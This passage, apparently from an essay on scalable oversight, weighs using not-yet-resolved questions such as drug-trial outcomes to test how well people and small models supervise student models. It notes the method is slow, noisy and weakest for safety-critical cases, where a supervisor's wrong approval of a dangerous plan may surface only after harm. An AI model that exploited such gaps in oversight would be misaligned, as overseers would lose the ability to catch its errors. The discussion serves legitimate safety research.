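One reply is that people and small models can supervise student models on questions nobody can answer yet, such as whether a drug trial will succeed. Researchers then freeze the student models and score them when the result arrives. Of the three replies, this one comes closest to refuting the argument, because no expert knows the answers when the supervisors give their labels.

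This approach is slow, though, and the questions that resolve within a year or two are unrepresentative. Many also depend on luck, so researchers would need a large number of them to separate two methods. The approach works least well for the judgments that matter most for safety. If a supervisor wrongly approves a dangerous plan, researchers may discover the mistake only when the plan causes harm. If the supervisor rejects a plan, they may never learn whether it was safe.
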